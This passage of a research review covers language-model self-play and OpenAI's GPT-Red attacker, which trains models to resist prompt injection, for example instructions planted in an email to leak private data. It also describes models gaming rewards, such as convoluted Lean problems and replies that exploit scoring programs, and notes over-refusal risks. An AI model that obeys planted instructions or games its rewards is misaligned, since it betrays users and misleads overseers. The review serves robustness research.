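| Model | Untrained | R-Zero, 3 iterations | R-Zero, 5 iterations | R-Diverse, 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

On the smaller model, R-Zero had lost almost its whole gain by the fifth iteration, while R-Diverse was still improving. Removing the memory component from R-Diverse lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of solution methods lowered it by 2.1. However, GPT-4o still classified 53 percent of R-Diverse's questions as repeats at the end. The larger model's score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, also fell from 16.7 percent before any training to 12.2 percent after R-Diverse, a decline that the averages do not show.

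Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing programs may not work in subjects that are hard to express as code. Jailbreaks are one such subject. Sorting attacks by strategy, as Liu and colleagues did for Self-RedTeam, is a rough substitute for comparing programs.

### Forbidding random words

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) studied the same loop on the same two model sizes in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. They found that the proposer's range of questions narrowed mostly between the first and second iterations. Measures of wording barely changed at that point, but the number of distinct question types, estimated from their meaning, stopped growing, as did a measure of how much a model could learn from the questions.

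To prevent collapse, Dineen and colleagues ban the proposer from using a random 15 or 25 percent of its vocabulary, redrawn for every batch, but exempt the tokens needed for formatting. The proposer can work around any missing word, but it cannot settle on a fixed template, because some of the template's words may be missing in the next batch. Dineen and colleagues think language self-play needs a limit like the rules of chess, which restrict the moves a player can make.

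The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after five iterations.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | 15 percent forbidden | 25 percent forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The stronger restriction raised the larger model's score by 4.4 points but lowered the smaller one's, perhaps because a smaller model has fewer ways to say the same thing. Two competition tests, AMC and the 2025 AIME, account for about 70 percent of the larger model's gain. R-Zero's AMC score had a standard error of 7.7 points, so the true gain could be much smaller. Two existing methods that keep entropy from falling raised the larger model's average to about 41.5 without making the proposer's questions noticeably more varied.

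The restriction made the questions more varied but did not make their answers correct. In this experiment, the solver trained on the answer that the proposer supplied with each question, not on a majority answer. The share of correct answers fell to between 32 and 39 percent by the end of every version of the experiment. Among the 8-billion-parameter proposer's questions of suitable difficulty, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the supplied answer on 163 of 510 without the restriction and 325 of 1,408 with it. The restricted proposer therefore supplied twice as many correct problems, but the share that were correct was 23 percent instead of 32 percent.

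Dineen and colleagues ran a cleaner test using only problems on which GPT-5-mini independently reached the same answer. They trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on each proposer's verified problems. The model trained on the restricted proposer's problems averaged 41.3 percent, and the one trained on the ordinary proposer's averaged 38.2 percent. The restricted proposer's advantage therefore does not come entirely from noisy rewards during self-play, although the sets may also have differed in size.

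The two studies disagree about how badly R-Zero does without a remedy. After five iterations, Li and colleagues found almost no gain left on the smaller model and a gain of 3.9 points on the larger one. Dineen and colleagues found gains of 8.2 points on the smaller model and 0.5 on the larger. The studies used different tests and solver labels, so their results cannot show which remedy works better.

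### Correct proofs of useless problems

Checking every answer does not guarantee useful questions. In Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments, a program rejected every faulty proof, yet the proposer learned to exploit its reward. It earned most for problems that the solver could prove in only a few of its attempts, and it could make problems harder by making them convoluted. Eventually more than 80 percent of its problems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10 percent of the target theorems, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver had more provable problems to train on than before, but they helped it less in proving the target theorems.

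To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, a frozen copy of the original model. The Guide scores each new problem for clarity and relevance to the target theorem, and the system multiplies this score by the difficulty reward. A problem therefore earns a high reward only if it scores well with the Guide and is suitably hard.

The researchers ran the system for 200 rounds, much longer than in most earlier work, and fitted a curve to estimate the share of targets it would eventually solve. The estimate was 67.1 percent with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. That difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 percent by which such estimates varied when the researchers left out part of the data. Still, the version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training.

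The list of unsolved theorems mattered more. Training with a proposer that had neither the list nor the Guide worked no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer but still showing it the theorems worked better. It did not work as well as training the proposer without the Guide, because the solver soon mastered everything a frozen proposer could write.

The full system solved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts. But the smaller model was trained on those targets, so the result does not show how well it would do on new theorems.

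The Guide also needed input from outside the loop. The researchers read problems from a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found. They then fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so it would use the right format.

### Filtering the questions or correcting the rewards

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared two ways of keeping self-play stable, the gate that admits questions to the training data and the reward that scores answers to them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both the proposer, which writes a Python program and an input, and the solver, which predicts the output. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so its reward does not peak when the solver succeeds half the time.

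Each of three settings can use the Python interpreter or do without it:

- The gate runs the program twice and admits the task only if the program works and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, every readable task enters the training data.
- The solver's reward is grounded if it depends on matching the real output. Otherwise each answer earns the share of 16 attempts that agree with it.
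- The proposer's reward is grounded if the system measures the solver's success against the real output. Otherwise the system uses the output that the proposer claimed its program would give.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The model had never seen this language, so familiarity with Python could not explain the results. The table gives the solver's accuracy in percent.

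| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71 | 61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Own claim | Grounded | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

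With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well as one rewarded for true answers. Every Python run collapsed with the gate off. Input prediction and code generation, which the training did not target directly, also improved with the gate on and collapsed with it off.

The collapse happened in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers, as in the coat example. Pu and colleagues measured this by subtracting true accuracy from the agreement reward. The difference reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, when nearly all the attempts agreed and nearly all were wrong. Solvers rewarded for true answers failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output can change from run to run, for example by depending on an arbitrary ordering, so there was no stable right answer to learn.

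Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without it. In the artificial language, however, solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate, because no valid expression could be ambiguous. This result limits the second claim, though they regard the language as having a gate built in.

The experiment shows that, in Python, checking whether a question has a definite answer protected training better than checking the answers alone. It does not show that self-play can work without outside information, because the gate that checks the questions also relies on the interpreter for grounding.

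### Can access to true answers make collapse faster?

In Python with no gate, a proposer with a grounded reward and a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster than a pair with no access to true answers, although both pairs ended near zero. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver can quickly reach agreement whether or not the shared answer is right.

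That explanation fits poorly with another of their claims, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. A simpler explanation may be that the grounded proposer earns reward when the solver's answers differ from the truth. If the solver is rewarded only for agreement, this pushes the proposer toward questions on which the solver's answers agree but are wrong. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

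The paradox is also limited to the speed of collapse. In the artificial language, the pair with the grounded proposer finished at 38 percent and the pair without it at 18 percent, so true answers did not make the final result worse there. With the gate on, the grounded proposer did no harm in either language.

### How much can the gate let through?

Pu and colleagues then gradually loosened the gate by admitting every valid task and each invalid one with probability $\varepsilon$, in runs where neither role had a grounded reward. Even when $\varepsilon$ is small, invalid tasks can make up much of the training data. If the proposer writes 10 valid tasks and 90 invalid ones, an $\varepsilon$ of 5 percent admits 4.5 invalid tasks on average, nearly a third of those admitted.

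The gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks widened well before test accuracy collapsed. At a leak of 5 percent, the gap jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test questions of the same kind barely changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent at a leak of 20 percent but only 0.4 percent at a leak of 40 percent, so a developer who watched only test accuracy would have had little warning.

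A broader average over several kinds of task hid the collapse for longer as the leak grew. With a strict gate, the average after training was 61.9 percent. At a leak of 40 percent it was 32.9 percent, slightly above its value before training, so almost all the benefit of training was already gone. The average fell below its pre-training value only at a leak of 70 percent.

Feng and colleagues' condition from the previous section would tolerate a much leakier filter, because it assumes that the filter's errors don't change what it receives next. Pu and colleagues make a similar point about a theorem by Rad and co-workers. For a fixed set of tasks, that theorem predicts useful learning as long as the check accepts valid tasks more often than invalid ones, which here means any leak below 100 percent. In self-play, the admitted tasks also shape what the proposer writes next, so errors can build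 up.

Loosening the gate later did not help either. When a run with a strict gate switched to a 5 percent leak after 150 steps, its accuracy was 48.1 percent by step 500, compared with 68.6 percent for a run that stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the 66.8 percent reported for a 5 percent leak from the first step. Results may vary a good deal between runs, which would also make the exact thresholds uncertain.

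Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stops improving. In training with no leak, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver reused old tasks, and then levelled off. By the end, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

### Two loops that kept improving

Some loops with weaker checks have worked. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a proposer received only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and wrote problems for a solver. For mathematics, the solver learned from the majority answer among four attempts. For programming, the proposer also wrote five tests for each problem, and the solver's reward was the share of those tests it passed.

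The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the 3-billion-parameter models. The third column shows a control in which the solver earned reward only for putting its answer in the required format.

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0 | Not applicable | 39.1 |

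Formatting accounted for less than half of the gain in multiplication, but the format reward alone could produce about 70 percent of the gain on linear equations. Training the proposer added only a little. With the proposer held fixed, the scores were 93.4, 56.3 and 34.3.

Several features probably kept these runs stable. The topics were narrow, and on multiplication the model already gave the right answer most of the time, so the majority answer was usually right. The proposer changed only every fifth step, which gave the solver time to learn from each version. Writing questions one at a time during training also produced more variety than generating thousands in advance with an instruction to vary them.

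The runs lasted only 100 steps, though, and the reported scores are each run's best test accuracy, so they would not show a decline after the peak. In one published example, the solver was asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, dropped a fraction, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts made the same mistake, training would reward it. Chen and colleagues warn that their method cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

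*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to general instructions, where a program can check few of the answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was both the proposer, which wrote requests, and the solver, which answered them. A separate reward model, trained on preferences between replies, scored the answers. The proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score.

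In some runs this zero-sum game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. Kuba and colleagues then had the original model rate each exchange on seven points, such as whether the request was clear and the answer useful, and added this rating to both roles' rewards. The proposer could no longer do well by writing nonsensical requests. They report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely. A penalty for drifting from the original model also discouraged meaningless requests. Scores from a different reward model tracked results on the final test more reliably.

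A trained model's score was how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's. Equally good models would score about 33 percent, because ties counted separately. Self-play from the original model reached 40.6 percent, close to the 40.9 percent from ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing dataset of instructions. Adding self-play after the Alpaca training raised the score from 40.9 to 43.1 percent, but adding the version without the quality rating lowered it to 40.0 percent.

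Most of the gain was on open-ended conversation, and results got worse on a set of typical chatbot requests. The proposer's requests also became less realistic. After 1,000 iterations, it generated a request for a submarine that could reach 100 metres using a single scuba tank. The solver's answer gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times that at sea level, but it is about 11 times. A reward for clear, helpful answers might not penalise such an error.

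### Is the reward or the data decisive?

Pu and colleagues argue that researchers have spent too much effort on improving rewards and should concentrate on what enters the training data. Their strongest evidence is that training with the agreement reward led to 67 percent accuracy with the gate and 0.7 percent without it. Chae and colleagues tried to improve Absolute Zero by changing its difficulty reward and failed, which also suggests that adjusting rewards is not enough.

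Bailey and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the proposer's reward. Most systems reward the proposer only according to the solver's success rate, and over a long run it learns to achieve the rewarded rate with worthless problems. Their proposer degenerated even though the solver trained only on proofs that had passed an exact check in Lean. Li and colleagues, and Kuba and colleagues, also got better results by adding terms to the reward.

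The two views are mostly about different failures. A gate that checks validity can exclude questions with no stable answer, but it still lets through valid questions that don't improve the solver. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, questions with no stable answer destroyed the solver's ability within a few hundred steps, whereas in Lean, valid but unhelpful questions made a long run level off slightly earlier. A developer would therefore need a working gate before refining the proposer's reward made much difference.

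Dineen and colleagues doubt that rewards for variety are enough, because R-Zero used one and its proposer's questions still became less varied. But R-Zero's penalty compared only the wording of questions within a batch, and R-Diverse did better with a broader penalty. Nobody has tested the disagreement directly by using the same quality score as a reward in one run and as a filter in another, with everything else unchanged.

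Safety games use both designs. AdvGame's check on meaning is a gate, whereas Self-RedTeam's faithfulness reward only penalises the attacker, and the defender still trains on the altered request. If the Python results carry over, AdvGame's approach should be more stable, but they may not carry over fully because a safety gate has to rely on a fallible classifier instead of an interpreter. A better gate also would not stop an attacker from repeating itself. OpenAI's GPT-Red addresses that problem by training its attacker against many defenders.

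## Self-play at the scale of a production model: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, by self-play and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model family it released in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues report that training GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as the whole reinforcement learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model, and they call it the largest documented safety training run. This scale makes GPT-Red the best available test of the fourth premise, that more compute improves robustness to inputs the model did not see in training.

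GPT-Red mainly practises prompt injection. OpenAI uses the term for both indirect injection, where someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and direct injection, where a user tries to override the developer's rules.

### Turning ordinary tasks into adversarial ones

OpenAI already had many tasks for training its models to search the web, handle email, call a developer's functions and write code. Wallace and colleagues turned these into safety tasks by letting an attacker edit one place in what the agent reads. For example, if the agent has to read the user's email to find a free hour for a meeting, the attacker may rewrite the body of one message, but not the user's request, the email tool or the agent's standing instructions. The attacker also receives a goal, such as getting the agent to send private data to an outside address.

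One training step then runs as follows:

1. A program chooses a task, a defender, the editable place and the attacker's goal.
2. The attacker sees limited information, usually the user's latest message and the original content of the editable place. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. The system discards these trial runs.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Programs and language models check that it respects the limits, for example on format or length. An invalid attack earns zero.
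4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both.

The conversion makes the supply of safety tasks grow with the range of work OpenAI trains its models to do. It also makes the safety tasks more realistic, since developers already considered the surrounding tasks worth training on. A model still generates the attacks, and a realistic task does not ensure that they resemble those of real attackers.

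For most tasks, the two rewards are not zero-sum. If the defender ignores the planted instruction but also abandons the user's task, neither side succeeds. The defender therefore can't do well by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious, just as a defender in Self-RedTeam can't win by refusing everything, because some of the seeds are harmless. Ignoring images doesn't help the defender either, because an attacker that replaces an image must preserve the facts the defender needs.

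The validity check rejects invalid attacks and penalizes the attacker for them. Without it, the attacker could earn rewards by changing parts of the record that no real outsider could reach. Wallace and colleagues also trained on jailbreaks. There they rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and asked only for a superficial change to it, since a reply would give the user nothing new. They judged the checks highly effective after inspecting examples, but gave no error rate. Some errors evidently got through in the direct tasks, because the attackers often exploited ambiguities in the rules or in the program that scored the replies. A defender that trains on such cases may learn to give replies that the program wrongly scores as good.

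### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Reinforcement learning makes the most rewarding behaviour more probable, as in entropy collapse, and against a single defender the same strategy may be the most rewarding every time.

Suppose there are three defenders and three strategies. Each strategy works 70 percent of the time against a different defender and 10 percent of the time against the other two. An attacker that meets only the first defender should always use the strategy that works best against it. Against a random mix of all three defenders, that strategy succeeds only 30 percent of the time, while an attacker that works out which defender it is facing can reach 70 percent.

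The remedy requires defenders with different weaknesses, because the attacker could go back to repeating a single attack if it beat them all. The attacker must also learn something about its opponent before committing to an attack, which GPT-Red can do in its trial runs. Wallace and colleagues found it especially useful to include defenders that were highly robust to different types of attack.

Wallace and colleagues tested the idea by training an early attacker against nine defenders, then trying the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. But the nine defenders were frozen, so the result does not show how varied the attacks stay when the defenders are learning too. Wallace and colleagues describe the finished GPT-Red's attacks as diverse after reading them, whereas Liu and colleagues,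 working on a far smaller scale, counted how many strategies their attacker used.

When only the attacker was trained, it did well against the model it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat itself. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' comparison of self-play with an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

### How far the noise is self-generated

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its opponents included GPT-5.5 and earlier models, so at this stage it was learning to attack models closely related to it. As in AdvGame, the attacker had its own weights. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red's weights private.

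After GPT-Red had finished its own training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, according to *Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), the post announcing GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 wrote none of these attacks, and the published accounts do not describe GPT-Red learning from its failures against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have trained against a fixed attacker produced by self-play, so the term "self-play" fits GPT-Red's training better than GPT-5.6's.

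GPT-5.6 practised its adversarial tasks through reinforcement learning, so nobody wrote target responses for them. The tasks, the attacker's goals, the limits on editing and the scoring rules came from outside the model. Programs could score many of the direct injections, and OpenAI scored jailbreaks with a rubric that measures how close a reply comes to a maximally harmful answer.

### A learning attacker compared with a fixed one

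The best causal evidence comes from a smaller experiment on direct prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model as the defender in three separate runs, each with a different attacker. The first attacker had fixed weights and followed a prompt. The second also had fixed weights, but it could try its attacks on the defender and revise them. The third learned during training. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests.

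The attacker did not seem to forget old skills as it learned new ones. When the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another.

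The held-out tests may have favoured the third run. OpenAI's standard tests of direct prompt injection use six sets of attacks. Four come from trained attackers, and a fifth mixes attacks from trained and fixed attackers. Only the sixth, TensorTrust, comes from outside OpenAI, and its attacks were collected in an online game in which people tried to break each other's defences. If the experiment averaged these six sets, as it appears to have done, most of the attacks resembled those the third defender had trained against. A separate result for TensorTrust would better show whether self-play helps against human attackers.

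The experiment also differs from GPT-5.6's training because it used a smaller defender, covered only direct injections, and let the attacker keep learning alongside the defender. It supports using a trained attacker to generate training data, but it can't show how much GPT-Red contributed to the production model.

### GPT-5.6 on attacks it had not seen

OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against a defender over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the half that succeeded less often and tested it on the other half. It also held back from training one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands.

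In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a copy of a 2025 public competition on indirect injection, with scenarios and goals that were not in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI also replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition. The table reports all results as attack success.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Attacks that succeeded, percent |
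|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back attacks, datasets and agentic coding | GPT-Red | No | 11 to just under 50 |
| Copy of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red | Yes | Below 4 |
| Original attacks from the competition | People | No | 0 |
| OpenAI's hardest direct injection tasks | GPT-Red | Yes | 0.05 |
| One strong class of direct injections | A specialised trained attacker | No | 4.1 |

The held-back tests are the most informative about the fourth premise, because their attacks were harder than those GPT-5.6 trained on or came from unfamiliar kinds of work. During training, the model's resistance rose on all of these tests, to 89 percent in the best case but only a little above 50 percent in the worst. Wallace and colleagues point out that ambiguous tasks and scoring errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests, so not every apparent failure is real, but robustness still carried over only in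 part.

The fixed attacks did better than GPT-Red, which could adapt, because the held-back tests included attacks chosen for their past success, while the competition figure averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including poor ones. A low average can also hide a weakness to a particular class of attack. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded only 0.05 percent of the time on average, but attacks from a trained attacker that specialised in one strong class succeeded about 80 times as often.

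No human attack succeeded against GPT-5.6, but this result is weaker than it looks because people wrote the attacks for the 2025 competition and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6. There may also have been little room for improvement. In OpenAI's copy of the competition, human attacks succeeded in only 13 percent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, a model from before the GPT-Red programme. The count of zero excludes one apparent success against GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues read and confirmed was a scoring error.

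GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the same scenarios. Some of its advantage over the human attackers comes from being able to test and revise its attacks, since an ordinary GPT-5.5 matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better once it could do the same. GPT-Red's training mattered more on hard targets. When the two models attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks, they did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

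Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not always better than people, who may think of kinds of attack it has never tried. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Dylan Hunn, one of its developers, describes its strength as extreme persistence in refining an attack it has already found. Training on its output gives a defender thorough practice, but only on the kinds of attack that GPT-Red finds.

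### When the training attacker also runs the test

GPT-Red supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training and then helped measure the result. The competition exercise was demanding in that GPT-Red could adjust its attacks based on GPT-5.6's replies. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. This gave GPT-5.6 an advantage it would not have against a new attacker.

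Han and colleagues avoided this in their much smaller study of consistency training, where they trained an attacker against each defended model in turn. OpenAI could do the same by continuing GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the defender and measuring how far the attack success rate recovers. A rate that stayed near 4 percent would be strong evidence of general robustness, while a rise to 50 percent would show that GPT-5.6 had mostly learned to resist one attacker's usual attacks.

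No published run isolates GPT-Red's contribution, which would ideally require a second GPT-5.6 trained identically but without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI instead compares successive releases, which also differ in their general abilities, their other safety training and much else. The comparison is harder to interpret because OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's post. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning for its browser agent. The last model in the comparison with no such attacks in its training was GPT-5.1, which resisted 5.2 percent of the strong class of direct injections in the table, compared with 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6. Because the gain is so large and OpenAI trained against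 this class of attack, the training probably accounts for much of it, but its exact share is unknown.

The claim about compute has even less direct support. Testing it properly would require training several attackers with different amounts of compute, using each to train the same defender, and comparing the defenders on outside attacks. OpenAI increased the compute from one version of the attacker to the next, and each release was more robust than the last, but the training tasks and base models improved at the same time. Wallace and colleagues attribute the progress to a combination of self-play training, more varied tasks and more searching by the attacker.

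The larger versions of GPT-5.6 were not more robust than the smaller ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, the flagship version, 3.32 percent against the cheaper Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, the cheapest. The differences are small, and a weaker model may sometimes resist only because it fails to carry out a complicated planted instruction.

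The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed despite the low averages. If each attempt independently had a 3.77 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 44 percent of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 98 percent of the time. These figures are probably too high, because real attempts are not independent: a scenario that resists one attack often resists the next. OpenAI also ran its exercise without the additional filters that protect its products. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

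### The effect on helpfulness

OpenAI reports that the training caused no loss of general ability and no increase in over-refusal, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim. The result is plausible because the defender is rewarded for finishing its task. It is harder to assess than the results of Irpan and colleagues or Paulus and colleagues, who published the share of harmless requests that their models answered.

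Training against prompt injection could also cause a form of over-refusal that ordinary tests would miss. When a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a setup guide or do what a colleague requests in an email, the agent should follow instructions written by a third party. Training in which planted instructions are always hostile could teach it to ignore such instructions too often, much as Gupta and colleagues found that models trained to ignore misleading cues also ignored correct ones. Most of GPT-Red's tasks require the agent to use information from outside sources, which offers some protection, but using a fact from an email is different from following a legitimate request in it. A useful test would measure how often the trained model completes tasks that require following legitimate third-party instructions.

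### Outside tests and later models

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, continued the GPT-Red approach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent on OpenAI's test of indirect injections. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 percent, which matches Sol's rate, to 0.21 percent. Astra resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections.

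Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran a comparison that depends less on GPT-Red, testing both models on 1,810 selected attacks from its own competitions. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed at 27.0 percent for Sol and 8.5 percent for Astra. The table lists these estimates beside the rates that OpenAI's own results would imply for 15 independent attempts.

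| Source of the attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol, percent | GPT-6 Astra, percent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, converted to 15 attempts | 44 | 3 | About fourteenfold |
| Gray Swan's competitions | 27.0 | 8.5 | About threefold |

The improvement on outside attacks is real but much smaller. Some of Astra's robustness may be specific to GPT-Red's style, though other explanations are possible. Gray Swan had selected its attacks, and the conversion assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. The Astra version that Gray Swan tested also had safeguards enabled, which could have made its result better than the model alone would achieve. Such safeguards can have a large effect. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in a browser test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7 percent of the time against the model alone,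 but none succeeded across 129 scenarios once Anthropic added a scanner for planted instructions and a check on risky actions.

*Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026) reports further results that Anthropic published from a Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks. Over 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against Sol and 2.0 percent against Opus 5. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, chose to publish this comparison, which uses a different set of attacks from OpenAI's. But GPT-Red is internal to OpenAI, so the result suggests that a developer can reach stronger resistance without it. Sol's scores of 20.0 and 27.0 percent on the two sets also show how much the choice of attacks affects the outcome.

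Jailbreak results also test how far the training carries over. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less practice with jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations, and images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August versions of the models, reports that Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks only about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI considers these scores provisional and measured them at the lowest reasoning setting. Still, the lack of a clear gain is consistent with the method's benefits depending on what its attacker has practised. An older test of injections through connected apps was no help in judging progress, because GPT-5.3 Instant already scored 99.8 percent and Sol scored 100.

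Astra improved at resisting multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI considers this promising evidence of generalisation, because the attackers in that test had supplied no training data and were quite different from those that had. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests also came from an attacker kept out of training, which is a better design than testing with GPT-Red alone. Astra refused fewer harmless requests than Sol while handling harmful ones more safely. But OpenAI also introduced new robustness techniques for Astra, so these results reflect the whole training process, not only the GPT-Red approach.

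Robustness remains an open problem because GPT-Red is still finding new attacks and models have not become steadily more robust. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copied themselves from one simulated agent to another (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI plans to train future models against them. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI observed a decline in both models' jailbreak resistance and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.
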